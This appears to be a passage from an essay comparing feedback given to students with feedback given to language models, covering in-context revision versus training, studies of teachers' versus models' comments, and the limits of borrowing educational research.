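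A language model revising its answer in context is like a student making another attempt. A student who corrects a sum will probably remember something about it, but the model's weights don't change. Training does change the weights, which corresponds roughly to retention, but it doesn't guarantee that the model can solve new problems. For example, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score on the programming problems it trained on but lowered its score on new ones. A model can also come to depend on feedback. When Song and colleagues trained a model on two-turn exchanges, its second answers improved but its first answers hardly did, much like the people who practised with constant feedback on their results.

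Neither of the 2026 experiments with students tested the students later. Their results are therefore closest to those for revision in context, and they provide no evidence about which comments would teach students, or models, something lasting.

### Comments by teachers and by models

Models now write feedback for students and for one another, so it matters whether their comments resemble a teacher's. In *Beyond Score Accuracy*, Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026) compared teachers' and models' comments on 3,041 answers to computer science questions at a Spanish university. Teachers flagged a misconception in 15.0 percent of their comments, while three inexpensive models did so in 4.8 to 7.4 percent. The models made suggestions in 75 to 92 percent of their comments, and the teachers in 16 percent.

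The researchers counted these features with keyword rules, so the word "incorrect" would count as flagging a misconception but a tactful explanation of the same error might not. The teachers' comments were also more than twice as long as the models', and relative to length, the models flagged misconceptions about as often as the teachers did. On the weakest answers, however, teachers flagged misconceptions in 31.5 percent of comments and the models in only 5 to 7 percent. Length doesn't explain this gap, because teachers tended to write slightly less on weaker answers. The models also praised about half of the weakest answers, and the teachers fewer than a quarter.

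A critic that points out omissions but misses errors would also train another model poorly. Training on rubrics has a similar weakness, because it can reward a model for covering more topics even as its answers become less accurate.

Teachers also change what they comment on. Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing*, sorted comments on student writing into seven types, such as mistakes, requests for more detail and reminders of the assignment. None of the six models they tested matched the way teachers adapted their comments to the stage of the draft and the student's level. But they compared the models with only three teachers and did not test whether those teachers' students learned more as a result, so a model that differs from these teachers could still give useful advice.

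### Where the analogy breaks down

The table sets some of the student experiments beside the model experiments, using FELT's content types:

| Case | Source | Content type | Timing | How the learner takes it in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's equations | An adult or a computer | Learner status, sometimes goal | After each problem or at the end | Remembers it for later problems |
| College assignments | Instructors | Varied between classes | At once or days later | Reads it before later tests |
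| Biology homework | GPT-5 | Learner status, procedural, peripheral | At once | Revises the answer |
| Web development course | Tests and GPT-4o | Learner status, often procedural | After each faulty program | Revises the program |
| InstructGPT | Contractors | Learner status | After whole answers | Reinforcement learning |
| Summaries revised from critiques | Annotators | Learner status, procedural | After a whole summary | Imitation of the revisions |
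| SDPO | Tests and successful attempts | Learner status, goal | After a group of attempts | Self-distillation |
| Critics that know the answer | GPT-4.1 mini | Learner status, procedural | After each wrong answer | Revision in context |
| Exact word counts | A checking program | Learner status, procedural | After each draft | Revision in context |
| Users' complaints | Users | Mixed | In the next message, with training later | Self-distillation or preference training |

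The biggest difference is in the last column. A student has to read a comment, understand it and decide to act. InstructGPT's contractors affected the model only through changes to its weights, which have no classroom equivalent. Educational findings about how people read comments apply more naturally to revision in context, where the model at least has the comment in its prompt.

Students also get tired, lose interest and worry about what the teacher thinks. Fyfe's experiments suggest that an adult's presence alone can make helpful feedback harmful. A model doesn't get bored after many problems, but its answers may get worse as earlier attempts accumulate in the conversation.

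Researchers can also test the same model under every condition, starting from identical weights each time. Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson had to compare different children, assigned at random, because a child who has learned the method can't start over. With a model, researchers can give the same draft ten kinds of feedback and collect hundreds of revisions for each. But even a thousand runs of one model are evidence about only one learner, and other models may respond differently. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which are about the same size, responded very differently to a request to delete a few words.

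### How far to rely on research on students

Borges and colleagues argue that educational research is a better guide than intuition for designing feedback for models. Decades of experiments have shown which differences in feedback are worth testing, such as whether a comment states the answer or explains how to find it. Some of these differences also matter for models. For example, longer comments sometimes make revisions worse, as Shute's work would suggest.

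One argument against relying on this research is that its explanations involve memory, attention and self-esteem, which models may lack or have only in a very different form. Even when a result carries over to models, it may have a different cause. Praise and a positive tone went with worse revisions among the biology students, and a positive tone also went with worse revisions among the translation models. A threat to self-esteem would be an odd explanation for the models' results, which makes it more plausible that vaguer criticism was part of the problem for the students too.

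The second view seems right about effect sizes. If an explanation improves students' results by 0.49 standard deviations, there is no reason to expect a similar effect on a model. The experimental designs are safer to borrow. Developers could teach one copy of a model a method, leave another copy alone, give both the same feedback and test them on new problems, all without recruiting participants.
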